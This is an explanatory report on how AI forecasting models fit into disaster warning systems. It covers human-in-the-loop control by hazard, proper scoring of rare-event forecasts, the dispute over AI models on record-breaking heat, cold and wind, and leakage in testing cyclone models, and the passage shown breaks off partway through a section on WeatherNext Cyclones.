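# Human oversight and feedback in AI-based disaster warning systems

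## How a disaster warning is made and where AI enters

A disaster warning system consists of the people, instruments and institutions that detect a coming hazard and get those in its path to act in time. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), an entry in the United Nations disaster-risk office's official terminology, divides the work into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. Weather services have made computer forecasts since the 1960s, but forecasting programs that learn from past data, a form of artificial intelligence (AI), entered routine service much later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies global forecasts to national services, put its first such program into operation in February 2025.

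This section distinguishes four terms. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as a cyclone, flood, heatwave or earthquake. A *forecast* is a statement of what the hazard is likely to do, ideally with probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a river tops its banks by Thursday night. A *warning* is an official message that the hazard threatens a place and that people should act. An *alert* is the delivery of that warning to people, by phone, siren or broadcast. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference list for researchers who study warnings, counts alert messages as part of a public warning, and people often use the two words interchangeably. We separate them here because either can fail without the other, as when a correct warning reaches nobody.

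*Lead time* is the time between a forecast or warning and the event. A *false alarm* is a warning with no event, and a *miss* is an event with no warning.

### From observation to response

In *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, Reichstein, Benson and colleagues (2025) describe early warning as a chain that runs from observation through weather forecast, hazard forecast, impact forecast and warning to decision. For a river flood, the chain works roughly as follows, though countries divide the duties differently.

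The national meteorological service, which issues a country's official weather forecasts and warnings, collects measurements from satellites, radars and rain gauges. A hydrological service, sometimes part of the same office, reads the river gauges. Meteorologists forecast the rain. Hydrologists then estimate how much of it will reach the river and how high the water will rise. This estimate is the hazard forecast. The impact forecast then predicts which streets will flood and identifies who lives there. For this, forecasters need maps and local knowledge often held by the civil protection agency, which coordinates emergency response.

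The meteorological or hydrological service issues the warning. The civil protection agency adds instructions, and a mayor or district head often has the power to close a road or order an evacuation. Phone companies send the message to phones in the area, while broadcasters read it out. The Common Alerting Protocol, a shared data format, allows the same message to go out through all these channels. Finally, residents decide whether to leave.

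The chain can break at any handover. In their diagram, Reichstein and colleagues label the five handovers "bridges of death", a phrase they credit to the weather researcher Brian Golding. Before the flood in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021, the weather forecast and warning were timely and correct, but the impact was not anticipated and adequate preventive measures were not taken. A few weeks earlier, similar weather had hit north-eastern Germany and done almost no damage, because the land there is less hilly and its sandy soil soaks up rain faster.

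Storm Daniel killed more than 4,300 people in Libya in 2023, although television weather reports had predicted its landfall at least four days ahead. Reichstein and colleagues are sure that poor communication contributed, though they acknowledge it was not the only cause. A better weather model alone would probably have changed little in either disaster.

### Two kinds of model

A *physics-based model* predicts by solving equations for how air, water and heat move. It starts from a best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called the *analysis*. According to ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System*, the centre produces this estimate by combining the latest observations with a recent forecast, which helps fill in places where no instrument measured anything. The computer then divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates how conditions in each box change, a few minutes of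 weather at a time.

A weather model can only approximate anything smaller than one of its grid boxes, such as a single thundercloud. Smaller boxes help but need more computing power. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain et al., 2026) estimates that halving the horizontal spacing takes roughly eight times the computing power, because the model needs twice as many boxes in each of two directions and time steps half as long.

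A single forecast run shows only one possible outcome, and small errors in the analysis grow over time. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts of the same event with small differences between them. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes a physics-based ensemble of 51 forecasts, one made with the best available data and 50 with slight changes to the starting conditions and the model. If 15 of 50 forecasts show a river overflowing its banks, the estimated probability is 30%. Larger ensembles are needed to estimate the chance of rare events. A storm path with a true chance of 1 in 200 will most likely appear in none of 50 forecasts, but in about five of 1,000.

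An *AI weather model* learns to forecast from past weather instead of solving the equations. Developers give it the state of the atmosphere at some past moment and have it predict the state a few hours later. They compare the prediction with what followed, adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeat this over decades of weather. To make a forecast, the trained model starts from today's analysis, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. ECMWF runs its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) this way four times a day, out to 15 days. Each run takes only minutes on graphics processors, which makes large ensembles practical.

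AI and conventional weather models both start from today's atmosphere, rather than searching old storms for a match, but they differ in how they predict its changes. The AI model's rules are much harder to inspect than a conventional model's. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), hurricane expert Michael Lowry points out that forecasters do not know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong.

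The decades of weather data used in training come from a *reanalysis*, which uses a physics-based model to turn patchy measurements of past weather into a complete and consistent series of maps. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, covers 1940 to the present. ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* describes ERA5 as the default training material for most of the world's leading AI weather models.

Most AI weather models depend on physics-based models in two ways. They learn from a reanalysis that a physics-based model helped to make, and they start each forecast from an analysis that a physics-based system has just produced. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) presents both dependencies as normal in the field. If a weather service switched off its physics-based system, it would have no starting analysis for most of today's AI models.

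Some researchers are trying to remove the dependence on physical models. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, a regional model that learns from observations alone and competes with operational physics-based forecasts. According to the paper, other models that forecast directly from observations perform much worse than the operational systems. If this approach succeeded, forecasts would depend even more on observations. Shipway and colleagues warn that a system with no other input would be vulnerable to every interruption or recalibration in the observing network.

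### Where AI is in use at the end of 2026

Most research on AI for disaster warnings concerns the early stages of the warning chain. In *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*, Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 324 papers and found 55% relevant to knowledge of the risk, 38% to monitoring and forecasting, 6% to communication and 1% to response. About four-fifths of the case studies they mapped were pure research, with no working system or prototype. In practice, AI also tends to be used in the early stages, and how much it acts on its own varies considerably by hazard.

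In cyclone forecasting, AI informs human specialists. The model described in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 past storms. It produces 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, up to 15 days ahead. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that specialists at the US National Hurricane Center blend the model's output with that of other models before issuing a forecast.

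Some flood forecasts go straight to the public. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) report that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, and flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. Anyone can look up the river forecasts on Google's *Flood Hub*, where a notice describes flood conditions as approximate and for information only, and refers readers to official sources. The national service remains responsible for the official warning, even though a resident may have seen the forecast first.

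ECMWF is exploring its own flood model, described in its paper *AIFL* (2026). The developers trained it on 40 years of reanalysis and on records from more than 18,000 river basins. In use, it takes its rainfall from the physics-based system's weather forecasts.

Forecasting heat requires no special model, because temperature is a standard output of any AI weather model. A slide presentation by ECMWF (2026) illustrates AI's skill with extremes by showing one-day forecasts from its AI and physics-based ensembles alongside the temperatures observed on 30 April 2025, during an early heatwave, though a single afternoon is little evidence of general skill. A forecaster compares the predicted temperatures with the country's heat thresholds and decides whether to warn.

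Much of the work in wildfire warning is detecting fires that are already burning. Image-recognition software flags possible smoke in pictures from cameras on towers and hilltops, and a dispatcher typically checks the picture before sending a crew. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a technical report from the UN telecommunications agency, found that researchers commonly use one family of neural networks, built for images, to detect wildfires. Satellite mapping can reach the public more directly. According to Matias and Brandt, Google combines AI with satellite images to map the edges of active fires in 34 countries and shows them in its search and map services, including to drivers who are navigating.

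Earthquake detection is the clearest case of software that acts by itself. These systems detect earthquakes that have already begun rather than forecasting them. Android phones, for example, serve as a network of small seismometers. The software picks out the fast first waves, estimates the epicentre and magnitude within seconds, and sends alerts to try to warn people before the slower, more destructive waves arrive.

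There is little evidence on the use of AI to draft warning messages. A language model can write a first version of a warning, simplify it or translate it, and the World Meteorological Organization's overview *Artificial intelligence* lists multilingual and more accessible warnings as potential uses. However, ITU found no case in its collection that showed how AI could support the delivery of warnings or the instructions on how to respond. A chatbot that answers residents directly acts by itself, even if its makers call it an assistant, whereas a drafting tool informs an official who reads and signs the message.

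### How much time a person has

Practitioners distinguish three degrees of human control. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Under *full automation*, the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene before the output takes effect.

Which of these is possible depends mostly on the time available. A reviewer has only the lead time minus the time the message takes to arrive and the time people need to reach safety.

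The time available for human review depends on the hazard. Specialists usually have days before a cyclone arrives, enough to compare models, debate them and revise the forecast. With a fast flood, they have hours. A forecaster can often still approve the warning, but if a gauge jumps overnight, a service may prefer an automatic alert that the duty officer can cancel. An earthquake allows only seconds. Its destructive waves travel at very roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away. If detection and delivery take 10 seconds, people have about 19 seconds to get under a table, and a reviewer who stopped to study the signal could use up all of that time.

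| Use of AI | Usual time before impact | Who or what acts on the output | Usual degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone forecast | Days | Forecasters, then officials | Human in the loop |
| Flood forecast | Hours to days | Forecasters, then officials | Human in the loop; on the loop where gauges set off alerts |
| Heat forecast | Days | Forecasters, then health and city officials | Human in the loop |
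| Smoke detection by camera | Minutes to hours | Fire dispatchers | Human in the loop |
| Earthquake detection | Seconds | The alerting software itself | Full automation |
| Message drafting | Depends on the hazard | The official who signs the message | Human in the loop |

How much control people have over a warning has little to do with how much AI the system contains. Seismic networks sent automatic alerts before they used machine learning, and even the best AI cyclone model cannot issue a warning itself.

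Human control also applies at a particular step in the chain, so "a human in the loop" means little unless the step is specified. Nobody at ECMWF has to approve each run of the AI weather model, but a forecaster later decides whether the result justifies a warning. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can still turn that decision into a formality, especially when the machine has been right many times in a row.

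## Scoring predictions of rare and extreme hazards

A forecaster deciding whether a model's output justifies a warning needs to know how well that model has done before. This requires *verification*, the comparison of forecasts with what happened. Verification is mostly routine for everyday weather but much harder for record heat or a once-in-a-generation flood, because there are few cases and people tend to look back only at the disasters that occurred. That habit can make a bad forecaster look good, and it plays a large part in a current dispute over whether AI weather models fail on unprecedented weather.

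### Hits, false alarms and calibration

The simplest scores treat a warning as a yes-or-no statement and count the results.

Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 1,000, and a service warns on 20 days, 8 of them correctly. Its hit rate is 8/10, or 80%, and its false alarm ratio is 12/20, or 60%. Machine learning papers usually report *recall*, which is the hit rate, and *precision*, which is one minus the false alarm ratio. The false alarm *rate* is the share of all flood-free days on which the service warned, here 12/990, or 1.2%. Anyone who mistakes this rate for the false alarm ratio will think that only 1.2% of the warnings were false, when 60% were.

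A warning service can easily improve its hit rate or its false alarm ratio by letting the other get worse. If it warned every day, its hit rate would be 100% and its false alarm ratio 99%.

Most modern forecasts give probabilities rather than a yes or no, so they need a different check. One such check is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of a flood, a flood follows about 30% of the time. The outcome of one such forecast can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

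A useful forecast must be calibrated and also separate dangerous days from safe ones. Someone who gave the river in the example above a 1% chance of flooding every day would be perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone. A forecast can also be well calibrated in ordinary weather but not in extremes, so Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) check the extremes separately in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

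### The Brier score and proper scores

The Brier score measures the error of a single stated probability:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates scoring with a heat record. The local record is 40 °C, and the forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The record is one standard deviation below the mean, so the forecast probability of breaking it is about 0.84. If the record is broken, the Brier score is (0.84 − 1)², or about 0.025. If it stands, the score is 0.84², or about 0.71.

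A score as poor as 0.71 does not show that the forecast was bad. The record will stand in 16 of every 100 such situations, and even the best possible forecaster will receive that score each time it does. Over many such days, the forecaster's score will average about 0.13.

Could the forecaster do better by bluffing? Stating 100% instead of 84% would give a score of 0 when the record falls and 1 when it stands, for an average of 0.16, which is worse. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is

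(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the weather is. The first term disappears only when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A score is *proper* if no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, consider this property critical because it encourages honest and careful forecasting.

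Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. If we used the absolute difference between q and o instead of its square, honest forecasts of 84% would average 0.27 and exaggerated forecasts of 100% would average 0.16. Since lower scores are better, forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

Rare events bring another complication. A forecaster who gave the river a 0% chance of flooding every day would have an average Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent. Researchers therefore usually report a *skill score*, which compares a forecast with a reference forecast:

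Skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the reference)

A skill of 24% means that the forecast's average score is 24% lower, and so better, than the reference's.

### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

The Brier score deals with one threshold at a time. It does not distinguish a forecast that expects 41 °C from one that expects 45 °C if both give the same chance of passing 40 °C, although a hospital would care about the difference. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) calculates the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results:

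CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and x is the temperature that occurs. The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in degrees, and lower is better. In the example, it is 0.23 °C if the temperature is 41 °C, 1.45 °C if it is 43 °C and 2.44 °C if it is 38 °C. For a forecast that consists of one number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

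To focus on extremes, researchers use a *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which adds up only the part above a chosen threshold, such as the old record of 40 °C. With that threshold, the example forecast still scores about 1.45 °C if the temperature reaches 43 °C. If the temperature stays below 40 °C, the forecast scores about 0.60 °C as a penalty for the false alarm, whether the day was just short of the record or freezing. The score remains proper because researchers set the threshold in advance and score every day, including days when no record is broken.

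### The forecaster's dilemma

In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues cite the trial as an example of how the public tends to judge forecasts only after a disaster.

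If only the days with a disaster are scored, the Brier score is always (1 − q)², so a forecaster does best by stating 100% every day, whatever the true chance. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that forecasters have this incentive because nobody evaluates the forecast as long as the predicted disaster does not occur, and the forecaster looks brilliant if it does. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

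They demonstrated it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. They compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, the uninformed one knew only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast, a large bias given that the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better throughout.

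| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all cases, the extremist's squared error is ten times that of the perfect forecaster, but on the highest 5% of outcomes the extremist's error is lower. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates probability forecasts, is also misleading when it covers only the extreme outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranks the perfect forecaster first again. The dilemma is worst when the weather is hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part large enough, the perfect forecaster scored better even on the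 extremes.

The same selection makes an ideal average forecast look too low. Suppose a model issues only the mean of the bell curve above, 41 °C. Its errors cancel out over all such days. But the days that broke the 40 °C record average 41.3 °C, so on those days the forecast appears 0.3 °C too low. It appears 1.5 °C too low on days above 42 °C and 2.4 °C too low on days above 43 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given state of knowledge, raising the cut-off can never shrink the apparent shortfall of an ideal average forecast.

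### The claim that AI models fail on records

There is good reason to doubt that AI weather models can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, in a global test. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University, each of which issues a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

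The researchers divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into grid cells 0.25° wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017, roughly the models' training period. They then looked for values beyond those limits in 2018 and 2020. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, so each record is not a separate disaster.

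Over all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. Only Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature, and all three were more accurate on wind at nearly every lead time. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because these are trained on the same historical data.

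To guard against the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also plotted precision against recall, which accounts for false alarms. In a second check, they compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES performed better in both checks.

### Averages compared with single runs

The main objection is that a test restricted to extreme outcomes puts GraphCast and similar models at a disadvantage, because their training makes their forecasts milder than a single physically consistent run such as HRES. These models are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all the outcomes that could follow. If 38 °C and 44 °C are equally likely tomorrow, that average is 41 °C, whereas HRES might forecast 38 °C or 44 °C.

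*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) points out that scoring by squared error may give AI models an unfair advantage over physics-based ones, because AI models are trained to minimise this kind of error. This training may partly explain both why AI models score better over all days and why they score worse on record-breaking events.

Wessel and colleagues found that, on record-breaking days, ECMWF's physics-based HRES forecast was warmer than the average of its physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. Averaging the ensemble's forecasts produces this gap, so the gap is not evidence that the ensemble's physics cannot extrapolate.

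Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to separate the information in a forecast from how mild its values are. For each model and location, they used the past relationship between forecasts and outcomes to turn each forecast into a set of probabilities. If 41 °C has often followed a forecast of 38 °C, the probabilities reflect that. They then used the threshold-weighted CRPS to score the forecasts for all the days of 2020 that their data covered. GraphCast beat HRES on record highs and lows for every variable and lead time tested, up to 10 days.

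This result shows what the AI forecasts could achieve after correction, but it is somewhat generous because the method fits the correction to the same days that it scores. A service could not use the method in this form to predict records, because a correction learned only from past observations assigns zero probability to any value outside their range.

Biegert and colleagues also describe a follow-up study they wrote with Zhang, one of their opponents in the dispute. It compared HRES with operational versions of three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on the records of 2022, using the same starting data and reference data for all four. HRES performed best when the study considered only records that occurred. With the corrected forecasts and all days included, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records,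 while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The difference in ranking came mainly from poor calibration rather than from a failure to distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

### AI ensembles on record heat

An ensemble can give a 20% chance of a record even when its average stays below the record. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Both covered land areas in 2022 and adjusted their scores for differences in ensemble size.

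| | Wessel and colleagues | Van Velthoven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI ensembles | WeatherNext 2; WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast | WeatherNext 2; ArchesWeatherGen; U-Cast; GenCast-mini |
| Hazards | Heat | Heat, cold and wind |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Lead times | 12 hours to 5 days | 2 to 10 days |
| Period that sets the records | 1979–2017 | 1979–2021 |
| Main reference data | ECMWF's operational analysis | ERA5 |

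In Wessel and colleagues' test, WeatherNext 2's three-day forecasts of heat records improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by 24%, and WeatherGen's by 21%. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. For 19 July 2022, when London broke its heat record, no member of the physics-based ensemble reached the observed temperature either 36 or 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave such heat a substantial chance.

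Weather services rarely use a raw ensemble, so Wessel and colleagues also tested the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The correction improved the raw ensemble's Brier score by 14%, less than the improvement from either AI model. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, with only 9–16% hotter than all its members, so it would have ranked level with them on that measure alone. But it achieved this partly by predicting too many records: only about 72 occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the raw physics-based ensemble.

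Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI did better on heat as well. Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. By day 10, the gains had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

They then raised the threshold to two standard deviations above the old heat record, calculating the standard deviation from the yearly maxima for that place and month. The two-day advantage grew to 55–62%. If AI models were generally unable to predict temperatures beyond past records, their advantage should have shrunk. However, only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded this threshold in the whole year, and many may belong to the same heatwaves.

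Much of the improvement on heat also came from days when no record fell. At the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain two days ahead came from lower penalties on such days. At the higher threshold, the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many events as occurred. Avoiding false alarms is valuable in a warning system, but it doesn't show that a model can predict the records that do occur. On those 28 extreme cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Because of the forecaster's dilemma, that figure is a poor basis for ranking the models, but it is still useful to forecasters.

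For cold, by contrast, all four AI ensembles did better on the records that occurred when forecasting two days ahead at the stricter threshold, so their advantage did not depend on days without records.

### Weaker results for wind

In forecasts of wind records two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble. The fourth, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse, and it was still worse at longer lead times. GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, so its results are weak evidence of how well the full model performs.

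Two of the larger AI systems, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2, also did worse than the physics-based ensemble, by almost 5%, when predicting winds well beyond the old records ten days ahead. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every lead time and every margin above the records. But when the score covered all wind speeds instead of just the records, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were nearly 20% worse than the ensemble two days ahead, so a model that is better at the extremes can still be worse overall.

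Van Velthoven and colleagues also reran the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, on a coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues used. For wind records that occurred, HRES had the smallest errors at every lead time they tested, whichever reference data they used. When they instead selected cases in which both HRES and an AI model had predicted a wind record, the AI models were more accurate against ERA5, but the results against the operational analysis were mixed.

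### The choice of reference data

All these tests need a record of the actual weather. Researchers use either the ERA5 reanalysis or the analysis from which ECMWF starts its operational forecasts. ERA5 uses an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model, with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the operational analysis.

ERA5 and the operational analysis often show different heat records. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. For some of the mismatches, the other dataset had a record on a nearby date or in a nearby grid cell.

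The choice of dataset used for scoring can change which forecasts score best. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the typical error (the root mean square error) of two-day forecasts for the heat records that ERA5 showed in 2020. They repeated the measurement against each dataset, using the same forecasts and cases.

| Model | Error against ERA5 (°C) | Error against ECMWF's operational analysis (°C) |
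|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The models' ranking on yes-or-no scores also reverses when the reference dataset changes. With ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast had a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm ratio of 26% for heat records, compared with 25% and 65% for HRES. With the operational analysis as the reference, GraphCast had a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm ratio of 60%, compared with 68% and 56% for HRES.

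The most likely reason is that models reproduce the quirks of the data they were trained on or start from. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, whereas HRES starts from the operational analysis and shares its physics. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and judged each model against its own dataset. They also scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis alone, and HRES again performed best.

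In that check, the operational GraphCast still lost, even though it had received extra training on the operational analysis for 2016–2021, which includes the test year. The choice of reference data therefore cannot explain all of Zhang and colleagues' result. The mildness of average forecasts better explains this part of it.

The October results are sensitive to the reference data too. Measured against ERA5, Wessel and colleagues' AI ensembles had a worse Brier score than the physics-based ensemble for heat records three days ahead, but a better one 12 hours later, when it was daytime over most of the world's land. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, switching to the operational analysis eliminated the advantage of three of the four AI ensembles at the ordinary heat-record threshold, though the advantage mostly returned at thresholds further beyond the record.

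Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, defining records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen's gains were 7% and 16%. Station readings are not fully independent of the reference data, since they feed into both ERA5 and the operational analysis, but neither AI model trained on them directly. This is the best evidence so far that the AI advantage on heat is more than an effect of the reference data. However, about half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles.

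### Which claims survive

Zhang and colleagues were right that raw single forecasts from these AI models are too mild on record-breaking days, at least for wind, where the finding does not depend on the reference data. A forecaster should therefore not simply compare such a forecast with a warning threshold. Biegert and colleagues give the example of a temperature forecast just below the threshold, which still leaves a real chance of extreme heat if similar forecasts have often preceded it.

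Caution is also justified at longer lead times. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead. Several matched or beat physics-based forecasts on temperature overall, but most underestimated the peaks, and ECMWF's physics-based system had a higher hit rate than any of them. Hit rate does not account for false alarms, so this result does not settle which system was better overall.

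The evidence does not support the general claim that AI models have a built-in cap. Even an ideal average forecast would produce errors that grow with the size of the record. Contrary to what was predicted, AI ensembles do not share the problem for heat, and mostly do not for cold. The evidence for wind is too mixed to decide.

None of this proves that AI models can predict weather unlike anything in their training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. To test extrapolation directly, researchers could remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still predict them.

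The claim that AI ensembles predict record heat better than the physics-based ensemble is currently based on one year, 2022, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Neither October study tested rainfall, and cyclones need separate evaluation. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells more than 150 kilometres wide at the equator, which are too coarse to show local peaks or gusts. Testing more years would require developers to release more archived ensemble forecasts.

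## Testing an AI model before it is used for warnings

Forecasters need evidence from three kinds of test before they rely on an AI model for warnings. The first is a *test on past events*, such as storms or floods. The second is a *real-time trial*, in which the model runs alongside existing models, on live data and to the same deadlines, before anyone knows the outcome. The third is a *local test*, which compares the model's output with measurements from the place where the service will issue warnings.

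A test on past events can cover hundreds of cases, but it may give the model information that no forecaster had at the time. A real-time trial prevents this, though one season brings few storms. Either can miss a weakness in one region if the results are only averages over an ocean or the globe. A local test can find that weakness, but it usually has the fewest cases.

### How answers leak into a test

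The main danger in testing a model on past events is *leakage*, where information from the test cases reaches the model during training. Weather data leak easily because the atmosphere changes little in six hours. If developers randomly divided the hours of one typhoon between training and testing, the model could be trained on noon and midnight and tested on 6 p.m. Developers therefore split the data by date. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark for cyclone forecasts, splits storms by calendar year and requires entrants to keep 2023 out of training.

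The starting data can also leak later information into a forecast. The ERA5 reanalysis combines observations in 12-hour windows, one of which runs from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., so its map for midnight can draw on measurements made up to nine hours later. Some models in the benchmark started from ERA5, and Gomez and colleagues warn that this inflates the scores of the corrected versions.

Developers can also leak information from the test data into a model when they choose its design. If they try twenty designs and keep the one that does best on the test year, they have used that year's data to help build the model.

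### WeatherNext Cyclones on the storms of 2023 and 2024

Alet, Andersson and colleagues guarded against leakage in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Google's WeatherNext Cyclones model. They settled the training procedure first, then trained a new version for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year. The Hugging Face page *WeatherNext Cyclones*, which is for a third-party copy of the model, lists the cut-offs as 2022 for the 2023 test, 2023 for the 2024 test, and 2024 for the version that ran live in 2025.

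The main comparisons were with three systems:

- ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a leading guide to a storm's *track*, the path of its centre.
- HAFS, a US physics-based model with a fine grid around the storm, built to predict *intensity*, the strongest sustained wind. The test had HAFS forecasts only for the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific.
- GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier AI ensemble.

A fair test must also use only the forecasts that would have been available by the deadline. In *Forecast Verification Report*, the US National Hurricane Center's review of its 2025 season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain that the main US global model finishes its noon run about an hour after the official 3 p.m. forecast goes out. Forecasters therefore take the previous run and shift it to match the storm's latest position and strength. Alet and colleagues made a similar adjustment.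 They assumed a six-hour delay for ECMWF's ensemble, although forecasters typically wait 12 hours for it, which favoured the competing ensemble.

The gain was measured as extra lead time for the same error. WeatherNext Cyclones reached an average position error of 300 kilometres 27 hours later in the forecast than ECMWF's ensemble did. The ensemble had gained only about 22 hours between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. For intensity, the gain was 40 hours at an average error of 15 knots (28 km/h). Google DeepMind says the overall improvement is roughly a day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

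The 40-hour figure comes from a comparison with HWRF, a US hurricane model that newer ones have superseded. WeatherNext Cyclones also had a lower average intensity error than HAFS at almost all lead times, but HAFS did better in a fair number of individual cases. Part of the average advantage comes from comparing its ensemble mean with a single HAFS run, since averaging cancels random errors. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this but say that forecasters use ensemble means in practice.

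The rule for choosing cases is a more serious limitation. In the main comparisons, a forecast counted only if every model predicted an active cyclone and the real storm existed at that time. During peer review, one referee objected that this favours a cautious system that misses many storms but predicts a few very well, and asked for hit rates. The rule also excludes false alarms, in which a model predicts a storm that never forms.

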